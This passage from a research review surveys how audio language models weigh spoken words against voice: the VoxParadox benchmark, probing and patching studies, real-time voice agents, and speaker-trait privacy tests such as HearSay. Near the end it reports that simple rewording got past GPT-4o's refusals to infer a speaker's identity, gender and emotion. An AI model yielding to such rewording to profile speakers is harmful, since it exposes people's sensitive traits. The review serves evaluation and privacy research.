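The results for wordless sounds fit the team's explanation less well. "Neutral" was still the most common answer to laughs and sighs, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the lack of words to guide interpretation. A simpler possibility is that these models are bad at recognizing emotion from sound and answer "neutral" when they have little evidence. In the mismatched condition, the models mostly answered "ridicule" or "frustration". They seemed to detect sarcasm but not the specific emotion behind it, and none of the five did better from the audio than a program that always gave the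 most common label.

### VoxParadox: voices that contradict their words

LISTEN covers only emotion, and most of its sentences make no claim about the speaker. In *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani (2026) introduced VoxParadox, a test in which the speaker states the wrong answer outright. It has 2,000 synthetic clips, 200 for each of ten tasks. Three tasks concern the speaker's age, gender and emotion, and one concerns intonation. In two others, the model must count the speakers or find another clip of the same speaker. In the remaining four, it must put three segments in order by pitch, volume, speed or vocal range.

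For each clip, the team chose a true label and a conflicting false one. GPT-4o wrote a script that claimed the false label and avoided the word for the true one. A speech synthesizer then read the script in a way that matched the true label. In one gender example, a man's voice starts a sentence with "Being female", and the question is "What is the speaker's gender?", with both labels among the options.

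Where possible, the team avoided asking the synthesizers for vague styles. It used stock voices that the company ElevenLabs had labeled by age and gender. To test pitch, it generated one sentence in which the speaker claims to have a high-pitched voice, used software to make a higher and a lower copy, and joined all three versions in random order. To test speaker counting, it had several synthetic voices all state the same wrong number of speakers.

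The team kept only clips that Whisper transcribed exactly as written. Emotion is harder to control, so they also ran an emotion classifier on each emotional clip, played backwards so that the words wouldn't affect the result, and discarded clips with wrong or unclear results. Finally, 60 people judged each of 200 randomly chosen clips. When asked what the voice conveyed, they gave the true label in 80.9% of responses, with 100% accuracy on gender, 61.1% on age and 60.9% on emotion. When asked what the words claimed, they gave the false label 88.7% of the time.

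Pang's team scored each model on ground-truth accuracy, the share of answers that match the voice, and adversarial-label agreement, the share that match the false claim. Gender has two options and the other tasks have four, so random guessing would get about 27.5% on each measure. The 12 models averaged 15.33% for accuracy and 64.34% for agreement.

| Model | Gender | Age | All ten tasks | Agreement with the false claim |
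|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 2 | 99.0% | 35.0% | 30.85% | 29.80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 15.0% | 24.70% | 60.45% |
| MiMo-Audio | 50.0% | 7.5% | 19.60% | 68.95% |
| Kimi-Audio | 24.5% | 9.0% | 19.00% | 69.55% |
| Step-Audio-R1 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 17.45% | 69.25% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 16.0% | 10.0% | 17.40% | 68.50% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 3.0% | 2.0% | 14.85% | 70.25% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 4.5% | 17.5% | 10.60% | 80.65% |
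| GPT-4o Audio | 1.0% | 4.5% | 8.60% | 81.55% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.0% | 1.5% | 7.95% | 75.20% |
| VITA-Audio | 3.5% | 3.5% | 6.85% | 75.45% |
| SALMONN | 12.5% | 10.0% | 6.10% | 22.45% |

Eleven of the 12 models scored below chance, which they could do only by picking up the false claims. SALMONN is a partial exception, because many of its replies contained no usable answer. This problem didn't show up on MMSU, a standard test of spoken-language understanding in which the words don't systematically contradict the voice. On its paralinguistic questions, Step-Audio-R1 scored highest of the 12, at 54.51%.

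Audio Flamingo 2 scored 99% on gender. Pang's team suggests this may be because its encoder learned to match sounds with written descriptions instead of learning to transcribe speech, but the same model scored 0% on emotion. The age results need more caution than the gender results because a synthetic voice has no age. The "true" label comes from the voice's catalogue entry, and human listeners often disagreed with it.

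A model can score near zero on gender in VoxParadox and still be able to tell men's voices from women's. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 2.0%, but Peng and colleagues found that it identified gender correctly 96.5% of the time in IEMOCAP, the corpus of acted conversations, where speakers rarely state their gender. The VoxParadox score therefore measures text dominance, a model's tendency to answer from the words when words and voice disagree.

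Whether text dominance is a mistake depends on the question. The human judges were told to judge by vocal delivery, while the models were asked only for the speaker's gender or age. A speaker's words can be good evidence of both, since people who say they are old usually are. If a transgender woman with a deep voice says "being female", her statement is true, but a model that answered "female" based on her words would be marked wrong here. It would be marked right on Common Voice, where speakers report their own gender. The case for relying on the voice is stronger for pitch or the number of speakers, where a claim can't outweigh what is audible.

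Pang's team also played the clips backwards to seven models, reversing the correct answers where the order of sounds mattered. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy rose from 17.40% to 38.80%, and its agreement with the false claims fell from 68.50% to 28.90%. GPT-4o Audio's accuracy rose from 8.60% to 43.9%. A model that stopped following the words and guessed would reach about 27.5%, which accounts for about 10 of Audio Flamingo 3's 21 extra points. The other 11 must come from the sound, because with 2,000 clips they are too many to be luck. The emotion clips favored the models, though, because the team had kept only those whose emotion a classifier could recognize in reverse.

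### The utilization gap and a repair

Pang and colleagues tested whether the information was missing or just unused by training a small multilayer probe for each task on every second layer of Audio Flamingo 3's audio encoder and language model. On every task, the probes were much more accurate than the model's own answers, a difference the team calls the utilization gap. For matching speakers, the probes improved in the deeper layers of the language model while the model's answers remained poor.

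The probes also showed where some of the information was lost. For comparisons of pitch, volume, speed and range, the encoder's early or middle layers gave better results than its last layer, which is the one the language model normally receives. Many scores dropped again at the connection between the encoder and the language model. Linear and deeper probes gave nearly identical curves, and Qwen2-Audio showed the same pattern.

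The contradictory clips give a probe a shortcut, however. In the gender task, every male voice claims to be female and every female voice claims to be male. A probe that learns to reverse the claim could get every answer right without any information from the voice, whereas the model wasn't trained on these clips and had no chance to learn the reversal. The emotion task has the same problem, because Pang's team chose opposing pairs such as happy and sad. The team got more convincing evidence from a second experiment, which used similar tasks built from VoxCeleb2, a collection of real celebrity speech. The words there don't systematically contradict the voice, and the probes still beat the model's answers on many tasks.

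Peng and colleagues found the same gap in two other models, using different recordings. In Gemma-4-12B, a probe at layer 4 identified the higher-pitched of two joined segments 97.9% of the time. The model itself was right 49.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. As in the study by Koduru and colleagues, training gave the probes an advantage. For comparisons like this, Peng's team also gave the probes the start and end of each segment, so the gap overstates how much information the model leaves unused.

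A gap can also shrink when the probe is given a harder test. Peng's team trained its gender probe on one corpus and tested it on another. At Gemma's last layer, the probe was right only 56.6% of the time, although Rahul and colleagues had found gender almost perfectly readable there when they used a single corpus of read sentences. Some of what a probe learns is evidently specific to the corpus and unrelated to gender.

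Pang's team tried to repair both problems it had found, the loss of information on the way to the language model and the failure to use what arrived. The first part of the repair gives the language model a mixture of encoder layers. If *Z(l)* is the output of encoder layer *l* after conversion to the language model's format, the mixture is

*Z* = *α₁Z(1)* + *α₂Z(2)* + … + *α₅Z(5)*

Here the numbers 1 to 5 stand for layers 5, 15, 25 and 30 and the final layer. A small network takes the question as input and sets the weights *α*, which add up to 1, so the weights can favor different layers for a question about pitch than for one about emotion. The team trained this module first and then retrained the language model with it in place.

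The second part, direct preference optimization, trains the model on pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. It raises the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one, using a frozen copy of the model as the reference point. None of the training clips came from VoxParadox.

| Version of Audio Flamingo 3 | Gender | Age | All ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.0% | 10.0% | 17.40% |
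| Retrained without the mixture | 58.5% | 42.0% | 34.80% |
| Retrained and preference-trained, without the mixture | 79.5% | 46.5% | 40.30% |
| With the mixture | 100% | 55.0% | 60.00% |
| With the mixture and preference training | 100% | 56.5% | 65.20% |

The mixture had a larger effect than the preference training. Agreement with the false claims fell from 68.50% to 22.60%, and accuracy on MMSU's paralinguistic questions rose from 37.74% to 54.78%. The MMSU gain matters more for ordinary use, because the team made some of its training material using the same pitch, speed and volume changes as VoxParadox. Overall accuracy on MMSU fell by less than one percentage point.

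Individual scores can change when the benchmark is rerun. In *Enhancing How Large Audio-Language Models Hear*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran it with the released models and got 13.1% for the original Audio Flamingo 3 and 70.5% for the repaired one. The repaired model scored 15.5% on intonation, compared with the 47.0% reported originally. The repair still had a large effect, but differences of a few points between models probably mean little.

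Huang's team also tried a fix that required no training. It compared how strongly each unit in the encoder responds to the recording and to random noise, then amplified the units that respond more to the recording. Audio Flamingo 3 rose from 13.1% to 38.8%, and scored 83.0% on gender. Qwen2.5-Omni rose from 7.6% to 29.0%, and Kimi-Audio from 21.2% to 30.9%. Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio still scored only slightly above guessing, so much of their improvement came from following the false claims less often. Kimi-Audio's score on emotion fell from 83.5% to 18.0%.

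### Ordinary recordings and newer models

People's words seldom contradict their voices as flatly as they do in VoxParadox. Pang's team calls the benchmark a stress test and recommends also reporting scores on natural speech. The common real cases are sarcasm and concealed sadness, which both involve emotion, where synthetic speech is least reliable. Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, used clips of 91 actors to make a synthesizer speak sentences from Reddit in the actors' emotional tones. The majority judgment of listeners matched the intended emotion for only 64.6% of 150 clips. If people miss about a third of the intended emotions, a model's errors on such clips are partly due to errors in the labels.

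Peng and colleagues found a way to test ordinary recordings without inventing contradictions. They put 13,707 questions from six existing benchmarks to 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked each question five times. The model received the question alone, a transcript, a synthetic reading of the transcript, the original recording, or the transcript with the recording. Two differences in accuracy then estimate what the original voice and its background add:

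*S* = original recording − synthetic reading

*H* = transcript and recording − transcript alone

A female and a male synthetic voice each read the transcript, and the team averaged the two scores, so a model that judges gender by the synthetic voice is right once and wrong once. *S* includes any difference between natural and synthetic speech, and *H* includes any trouble a model has combining text with audio. The two measures have different flaws, so agreement between them is better evidence than either alone, although both depend on the same Whisper transcript.

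| Questions about | Models | Accuracy with the recording | *S* | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole recording, such as gender, emotion or background noise | 19 open models (mean) | 46.7% | 9.8 points | 8.0 points |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3% | 27.7 points | 23.8 points |
| Patterns within it, such as stress or changes in pitch | 19 open models (mean) | 33.5% | 3.1 points | 2.7 points |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 26.4 points | 22.6 points |

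Neither gain exceeded 1.2 points on questions about the words, as expected if the method works. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets far more from the recording than the open models do, so the near-zero VoxParadox scores of 2025 models are a poor guide to what a current model can infer from a voice. Gemini's scores don't show whether it would rely on the voice over a false claim. The averages also include tasks such as detecting echo, so they don't measure performance on gender or age specifically.

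Retraining helps on ordinary recordings too. Peng's team trained small additions to the layers of Gemma-4-12B and Qwen2.5-Omni where acoustic information became harder to read. Accuracy on questions about the whole recording rose from 34.7% to 53.6% for Gemma and from 56.7% to 69.5% for Qwen. Accuracy on questions about the words changed by at most one percentage point, because part of the training penalized any change in those answers.

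Other open models also show text dominance. Banerjee and colleagues tested six on emotional speech, and all six scored at least 34 percentage points lower when the words conflicted with the tone than when they matched it. Audex fell from 99.2% to 34.1%.

Newer closed models can also fail for reasons unrelated to words, such as the order of the clips. In a test from *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026), Gemini 3.8 had to pick the frustrated clip from a pair. It was right 94% of the time when that clip was in one position and 6% when it was in the other, so it was choosing almost entirely by position. If the frustrated clip had always been in the same position, the model would have seemed either excellent at detecting frustration or systematically wrong.

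## Checking whether a model uses the voice information it holds

A probe may detect the refund caller's gender from a model's layers even if the model's replies don't depend on it. Pang and colleagues found that probes did better than the model's own answers on VoxParadox. This gap could arise because the later layers never use the information, or because they use it but give the words more weight. The probe may also rely on a cue that the model represents for some other purpose. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether its answer changes.

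This problem came up earlier in research on text models. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models can encode linguistic properties that their main task doesn't need. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed removing a property from the vectors and measuring how much worse the model then does its main task. But removal can also do other damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared an older removal method with two newer ones. In two of three cases, deleting random directions hurt the main task more than deleting the property with the older method, so a drop in performance after using that method was poor evidence that the property mattered. The newer methods passed this comparison with random deletion.

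A convincing test of whether a speech model uses voice information has four steps. Researchers first check that the model can answer from the recording alone. They then probe each stage of the model (the encoder, the projector and the language model). Next, they alter the internal states and see whether the answer changes as predicted. Finally, they compare answers to multiple-choice questions with free answers, because the format can affect the result.

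### Swapping internal states between runs

Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, describe the usual intervention, called activation patching, with speaker gender as an example. In the clean run, the model receives a woman's voice and the question. In the corrupted run, silence replaces the voice. In the patched run, the researchers repeat the corrupted run but paste in some internal states from the clean one. If *P* is the probability that the model gives the right answer, the recovery rate is

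(*P*patched − *P*corrupted) / (*P*clean − *P*corrupted)

Suppose the probability of "female" is 90% with the voice and 50% with silence. If copying one layer's states from the voice run into the silent run raises it to 82%, the recovery rate is 0.8 (32 of the 40 percentage points), so those states carry most of the information the model needed.

In two DeSTA models, recovery rose gradually and levelled off after about layer 15. In two Qwen models it stayed near zero until roughly the last third of the layers, and in Voxtral it peaked early. In all five models, the most effective single position was the last one before the answer. The study left out recordings on which the model had answered wrongly, so it shows how voice information reaches a correct answer but can't show why a model fails.

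Patching can also test what happens when text contradicts a recording. In *Beyond Text Following*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same recordings and questions with and without a false written description. The models gave the answer supported by the audio 76.6% of the time without the false text and 18.0% of the time with it. Adding the text reversed the model's preference between the two answers on 64.1% of items.

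The team then took items that a model had got right without the text and copied its state at the last position from that run into the run with the text. This restored the right answer in 81% of cases on average, but in only 50% for speech emotion, the task closest to a speaker trait. Copying the states at the audio positions never restored the right answer, which the team takes as evidence that perception was not at fault. This control is weak evidence because the recording comes before the text in the prompt and models of this kind generally process their input from left to right, so the audio states should be the same in both runs.

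### Tracing text dominance through one model

Banerjee and colleagues carried out all four steps in a study published in October 2026. They built 3,594 items from two corpora of acted speech, covering emotion, sarcasm and what they call speaker identity. The speaker identity items only require the model to classify the speaker as male or female, so the study did not test whether a model can recognize a person. Unlike in VoxParadox, the false claim is in the written prompt. For a woman's voice, the prompt might contain a description of the speaker as an adult male, a question about the speaker's gender, and a warning that the description and the audio may not match.

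Despite the warning, the mean text-dominance rate on conflicting items was 0.78, or 0.86 with sarcasm excluded. The mean leaves out SALMONN, which the team scored differently. On gender, five of the six models repeated the false claim at least 89% of the time.

A high rate shows suppression of the voice only if the model can answer from the voice. The team therefore tested each model with audio and no claim, and excluded those that did no better than guessing. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 failed on emotion, scoring 9.9% when guessing would give 12.5%. SALMONN's accuracy on gender was 60.0% when the team ignored replies outside the listed options, but 45.3% when the team compared the probabilities the model gave to each option. The threshold was low, since Phi-4 passed although its accuracy in the ordinary test was 13.5% for emotion and 51.3% for gender. Qwen2-Audio, the model the team later traced,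 could clearly do both tasks, scoring 54.1% on emotion and 98.7% on gender.

From layer 13 of Qwen2-Audio's encoder onward, a linear probe identified gender perfectly for speakers who were not in its training data, and the projector lost none of this information. The estimated effect of text on the model's answer was about 18 times that of audio.

Multiplying the audio states by five left text dominance unchanged and cut the model's accuracy on control items from 100% to 10%. The team also tried back-patching, which copies audio states from late layers into earlier ones. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) had developed the method for conflicts over words, such as a recording that says "open" and a text that says "closed". In that paper, disabling the components that process text raised the share of Qwen2-Audio's answers that matched the recording from 33–44% to 67–85%,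 depending on the type of conflict, so the model still held the audio information. Back-patching raised the average share from 35% to 46% across models and languages. In the October study, back-patching had almost no effect on emotion, but it also failed on a rebuilt version of the original word task (20.7% to 21.3% on 300 items). Its failure on emotion is therefore no evidence that conflicts over words and over voices work differently.

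The team had more success when it weakened the text. In a transformer, each position gathers information from earlier positions through attention. Attention knockout stops chosen positions from drawing on others. But when the team blocked the direct path from the false claim to the answer at all 32 layers, text dominance in multiple-choice questions was still 0.98. The claim had already spread to the question and the answer options, so the model could still use it.

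For free-form answers, the team blocked the model from using the claim as it generated each new word. The table gives the share of answers that named the false or the true label, and the model's accuracy when the claim was true.

| Layers blocked | Emotion: false label | Emotion: true label | Emotion: claim true | Gender: false label | Gender: true label | Gender: claim true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
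| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Late | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Middle (10–21) | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| All | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

Blocking the middle layers raised accuracy when the claim was true and left it unchanged when the model had only text, so the blocking did not simply damage the model. The team concludes that the claim reaches the answer through a relay of intermediate positions. The samples are small, about 24 answers for emotion and 30 for gender judging by the published confidence intervals, and the true rate for emotion could plausibly lie between 0.21 and 0.57.

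The team also argues that multiple-choice benchmarks may miss repairs like this one, but its figures support a narrower conclusion. When it blocked every position after the claim in multiple-choice questions, the share of answers that matched the voice rose from 0% to 53% for emotion and from 7% to 72% for gender, although the model also lost much of its accuracy on control items. Multiple-choice questions can therefore show the effect of an intervention that covers enough positions. The team did not report results for the same block in both formats, so the effect of the format itself is unknown.

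All of this tracing comes from one model and two categories. The repair weakens true claims along with false ones. It would be harder to apply to a phone call, because a caller's words and voice occupy the same positions in the audio, so blocking one would block the other.

### Finding the stage that fails

In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) diagnose wrong answers with a method they call a probe ladder, which separates three kinds of failure. They used recordings in which one speaker says the same or nearly the same words as a question and as a statement, or in different emotions.

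| Failure | Encoder and projector | Late layers of the language model | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Probe can't find the cue | No clear category | Wrong |
| Interpretation | Probe finds the cue | Wrong or unclear category | Wrong |
| Use | Probe finds the cue | Right category | Wrong, or right too seldom |

The researchers examine the late layers with a logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to a layer's vector as if that layer were the last. They then check whether "question" or "statement" gets the higher score. This shows whether the category is available in the form the model uses to choose its words. An ordinary probe could detect the category even in a form the output step can't use.

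They then measure the model's recall on real questions under three conditions: transcript only, audio, and transcript with a written note of how the speaker sounded. The share of the possible improvement that audio achieves is

(audio − transcript) / (transcript with note − transcript)

If the three scores are 20%, 50% and 80%, the audio recovers half of the 60-point range. Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that the written note is an imperfect basis for comparison, because a model that favors text over sound will respond to it especially well.

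In seven of 11 combinations of model and dataset, the model held the voice information but failed to use it. Three models recovered 30–36% of the range when telling questions from statements. DeSTA2.5 recovered nothing because it answered "statement" for every clip, even though a probe could separate the two categories perfectly in its late layers. Other combinations failed earlier. Phi-4's encoder hardly represented emotion in one of the corpora, so changing its language model could not restore it. Audio Flamingo 3 had no real failure on one set of acted emotions, where it recovered 92%, but it recovered only 43% on another.

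To test whether the late-layer signal affects the answer, the researchers subtracted the average state for neutral clips from the average for angry clips and added the difference at the last position. In Qwen2.5-Omni, recall of angry clips rose from 36.6% to 100%. Similar edits moved the answers in the predicted direction in all 18 cases they tried, and so did states copied from real recordings. But a strong enough edit also made the model label some neutral clips as angry, so the edit biased the model towards one answer rather than teaching it to tell the clips apart.

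An intervention of this kind can also show that a property hardly matters for a task. When Bourrel's team shifted the gender direction in wav2vec 2.0, the model's transcription barely changed. Gender may still matter for other tasks, because each test covers only the task it measures.

### When the answers follow the words

In a study published in September 2026, Koduru and colleagues traced speaking style through three audio language models. Probes identified the style 78–80% of the time in every layer of Qwen2-Audio's language model, while in Qwen2.5-Omni probe accuracy fell from 81% to 74%. Yet Qwen2.5-Omni described the tone correctly far more often, so Qwen2-Audio made less use of the style information even though probes could read it more easily.

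They also measured whether each model's descriptions of tone varied with the words or with the style. Their leakage ratio uses normalized mutual information (NMI), a measure of how closely two sets of labels go together, from 0 to 1:

NMI(answer, words) / [NMI(answer, words) + NMI(answer, style)]

A ratio near 1 means the answers depend on the words, and a ratio near 0 means they depend on the delivery. The ratio was 0.977 for Qwen2-Audio, 0.844 for Chroma and 0.272 for Qwen2.5-Omni. Chroma described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven speaking styles, including laughing and whispering, while Qwen2.5-Omni's description changed with the delivery.

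The ratio is biased upward because the recordings contain many different sentences but only seven styles. When the researchers sorted the sentences into seven groups, the ratios fell to 0.787, 0.318 and 0.020. The models' order did not change, but Chroma went from mostly following the words to mostly following the voice, so the study's division of models into two types is reliable only for the two Qwen models.

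Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference between those two models to training, because Qwen2.5-Omni also learned to produce speech, which would reward preserving style. This is plausible, but the models also differ in their projectors and language models. The team retrained Qwen2-Audio's projector to keep style and suppress content, but the leakage ratio did not improve (0.977 to 0.979). They infer that no linear projector can separate the two. That conclusion is too strong, because a linear probe can already read style from the projector's output. The study used four speakers and did not run causal tests inside the models.

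### Production systems that act on the words

Outsiders can't patch a commercial system, but they can test whether it uses the voice by keeping the words fixed and changing the delivery. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) did this in June, in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, with OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and the Plus and Flash versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni. Each system played the agent in three kinds of call. As an emergency dispatcher, it called back someone who insisted, either calmly or while crying, that everything was fine. As a bank officer, it checked an $8,400 transfer that the customer authorized in a calm or a frightened voice. As a recruiter, it heard a sincere or a sarcastic offer to volunteer.

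In 119 of 120 calls, the systems acted on the words. They ended the call with the crying caller every time and approved the frightened customer's transfer all but once. Yet when the researchers played the opening clips and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, three of the four systems said yes far more often for the emotional delivery than for the neutral one. A language model with only the transcript said yes in 0, 0 and 5 of 20 runs, so the words alone did not reveal the answer. The exception, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, called the sincere volunteer sarcastic in all 20 runs and the sarcastic one in only four.

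Instructions helped in one of the three cases. When the researchers told the systems not to approve a transfer based only on the customer's words if the tone suggested pressure, Gemini escalated all five calls in which the customer sounded frightened, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash escalated two, and the other two systems escalated four each. When the systems acted as the dispatcher, a similar instruction made them mention the caller's distress more often, but they still ended the call in all but one run.

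The study also tested accent and age. Synthetic voices with five accents read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands. GPT Realtime 2 named the right accent in at most one of 15 runs per voice. When an Australian-accented voice read about Italy, the model called the accent Italian and cited pronunciation features that were not in the recording. A system's explanation of its guess therefore does not prove that the guess came from the voice. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus recognized the Indian accent in 13 of 15 runs and the Australian and French accents in 10 each, but the Mandarin accent in none. When adult voices read lines written for a small child, GPT Realtime 2 never gave an adult age in 40 runs, even though its instructions were to go by the voice if the voice and the words conflicted.

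All the speech was synthetic. Five listeners detected the intended emotion in every emotional clip, but they also reported it in 4 of their 15 judgments of the neutral clips. The 20 runs of each direct question used a single clip, so they show how consistently a system responds to that recording, not how it would respond to other voices. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) applies the same principle to more varied material, presenting each of 189 sentences in two contrasting emotions and asking a model which of two replies suits the speaker's tone.

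### Unused information and privacy

Most of the systems can identify distress when asked directly, but a reviewer who read only the transcripts of those calls might conclude that they cannot. A model can also fail to identify a trait when asked directly, yet do so after further training.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, showed that a model needs little training to use the voice information it holds. They wanted assistants to answer a child differently from an adult, for instance when asked how to fix a broken lamp. In Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, probes could identify age, gender and emotion well from layers 0 to 6 of the language model, but accuracy fell almost to chance in later layers. The team left the audio encoder unchanged and trained a small addition to layers 0 to 14 on 9,000 synthetic recordings, which took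 about 70 minutes on two graphics processors.

A reply scored 1 if it suited the speaker's trait, 0 if it was general and −1 if it suited the wrong group. For age, the original Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 0.010, with about half of its replies suitable, as one would expect if it answered everyone as an adult. After training, it averaged 0.945. Its average also rose from 0.100 to 0.965 for gender and from 0.015 to 0.503 for emotion. On 70 risky requests in children's voices, none of which were in the training data, the share of suitable replies rose from 7.1% to 97.1%.

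Since the encoder did not change, the vectors it passed on must already have differed between children's and adults' voices. The size of the gain is less certain, because the training and test recordings used the same 11 synthetic child voices. For gender, the team did test ten new voices. The share of suitable replies fell from 96.5% to 92.0% for Qwen2.5-Omni and to 68.5% for Kimi-Audio, so some of what Kimi-Audio had learned was specific to the training voices.

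This training was meant to protect children, but a company could use the same method to make an assistant respond to a customer's sex or apparent age for commercial reasons. A test that found no such behavior before the training would not rule it out afterward.

An attacker with access to a model's vectors can infer speaker traits without retraining the model. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) examined four general audio models that developers use to detect sounds in devices that listen continuously, a task that doesn't require knowing who is speaking. Attackers' classifiers still identified speakers from the vectors with a balanced accuracy of 0.43 to 0.72, and also recovered gender well. CLAP's vectors revealed the most about identity and YAMNet's the least, so developers who must send or store such vectors can reduce the exposure by comparing models for leakage as well as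 accuracy.

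## Measuring what a model will disclose about a speaker

Most people who might misuse a voice model can only ask questions of a finished product and never see the model's vectors. If a clerk plays the refund call to an assistant and asks how old the caller is, the assistant may name an age, decline, or give a reply that does neither. To judge which response is right, testers need a rule about what a model should disclose.

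### OpenAI's rules for GPT-4o

OpenAI published such a rule in August 2024 in its *GPT-4o System Card*, a safety report on a model that could listen and speak. The report describes how the company trained GPT-4o to handle questions about a voice.

GPT-4o was meant to refuse requests to identify someone by voice. It was allowed to name the speaker if the words revealed the name or were a famous quotation. For example, it was meant to answer "Abraham Lincoln" if a stranger recited "four score and seven years ago", but not to name a celebrity reading an ordinary sentence.

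OpenAI divided questions about a speaker's traits into two groups. "Ungrounded inference" covered conclusions that the audio alone could not support, such as a speaker's race, occupation, religion, intelligence, gender identity or criminal history, and GPT-4o was meant to refuse these questions. "Sensitive trait attribution" covered conclusions that the audio could plausibly support, such as accent and nationality. GPT-4o was meant to answer these cautiously, for example by replying that the speaker sounds British.

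The boundary between the groups is debatable. If speech is as poor a guide to nationality as *Vox-Profile* argues, guessing it would be an ungrounded inference. The card's lists also omit age, emotion and whether a voice sounds male or female, so a tester can't tell whether GPT-4o should have guessed the refund caller's age. A cautious answer discloses as much as a confident one, because the clerk learns the same thing from "they sound British" as from "they are British", with a warning that it may be wrong.

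OpenAI reported three scores, each the share of test questions to which the model responded as intended.

| Test | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a speaker when it should | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Identifies a speaker when it should | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Handles trait questions correctly | 0.60 | 0.84 |

On identification, the released model failed to refuse 2% of the requests it should have refused and failed on 17% of those it should have answered. The single score for traits does not separate these two kinds of error because it combines questions the model should refuse with questions it should answer. If 70 of 100 test questions concerned traits such as intelligence and religion, and 30 concerned accent, a model that refused everything would score 0.70. OpenAI did not publish the mix of questions, so the model's 16% error rate on traits could reflect disclosures,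 unnecessary refusals or both.

Training a model to refuse also leaves its abilities in place. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (2025) reports that simple rewording got past GPT-4o's refusals, and that the model then inferred identity, gender and emotion with some accuracy.

### What OpenAI reports about newer voice models

GPT-4o's rules are now out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI made GPT-Live-1 the default voice model for paying ChatGPT users and GPT-Live-1 mini the default for free users. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) does not repeat the 2024 rules or set new ones in their place. Internal and external testers tried to make the models misbehave, including on speaker identification and sensitive traits, but the card gives no score for either.

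The closest published scores are for a category called "personal data". GPT-Live-1 scored 0.96 on difficult prompts from real users, the same as its predecessor, and 0.97 on synthetic prompts, up from 0.90. It is unclear from the model's card whether the category includes guesses about a speaker based on their voice. OpenAI wrote the synthetic prompts as text from its safety policies, then converted them to speech. Such prompts can test whether a model refuses a spoken request, but testing what it discloses about a speaker from their voice requires recordings of real people whose traits the testers know.

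*One Model Talks Another One Thinks* reports that developers did not get GPT-Live at first and had to keep using GPT-Realtime-2 in July. When Bartelds and colleagues asked GPT-Realtime-2 about accents, it answered, as the 2024 rule allows, but it was usually wrong. Cautious wording does little to help the user if the answer is invented.

OpenAI has since released GPT-Live-1.1. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, it reached the paid versions of ChatGPT on October 15 and developers on November 20, Beijing time. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it. Developers can have it pass complex work to another model of their choice while the conversation continues. That model may follow different rules, so outsiders have to test the whole product.

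### HearSay: accuracy and refusals for 13 models

*HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, January 2026) compared what 13 audio language models would disclose about eight speaker attributes: age, gender, accent, weight, health, education, income and social stratum. The benchmark has 22,064 clips.

The team began with people who had given public lectures. An AI program read their official biographies and other public records, filled in a profile of each speaker, and marked every entry as stated in the source or deduced. The team discarded the deduced entries, had people check the rest against the source, and then cut clips from the lecture videos.

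Some labels came from sources other than biographies. Weight and health change over time, so the team took weights from a separate corpus of 345 speakers and health labels from 1,452 VocalSound recordings. These recordings contain no words, so the health results don't show what a model can infer from speech. Many of the age labels came from an existing dataset of celebrity ages.

The accent clips may have come from elsewhere too. In the published examples, the models quote words such as "Stella", "slabs" and "Wednesday", which appear in a paragraph that accent researchers have many people read aloud. If all the accent clips use that paragraph, a model can't infer the accent from the speaker's choice of words, and this would be the best-controlled part of the benchmark.

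Each model received a clip and a question about one attribute. The instructions cast it as a forensic voice profiler, told it to ignore the words, and asked for its best inference. GPT-4o mini then judged whether the reply was a refusal and, if not, whether it matched the label. The team calculated three measures:

- Inference accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of all questions, including those the model refused.
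- The refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by the number of all questions.
- The blind bias rate is the share of replies that name a given category when the recording is empty. It shows what a model tends to answer without any voice to go on.

Most models rarely refused. The nine that the team classes as open-source refused, on average, 0.62% of gender questions, 0.12% of accent questions and 20.08% of income questions. The income average is high mainly because two of the nine refused most of those questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 61.12% of income questions but 1.55% of gender questions, and it was right about gender 94.12% of the time.

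### Reading accuracy and refusals together

The OpenAI model refused most often. The results call it GPT-4o-Audio, while the appendix names the smaller GPT-4o-mini-audio, so they may not describe the model in OpenAI's 2024 card. Its accuracy on gender was 4.26%, which looks like excellent protection. But it refused only 63.44% of the gender questions. Its accuracy on the others was

accuracy / (1 − refusal rate) = 4.26 / 36.56 = 11.7%

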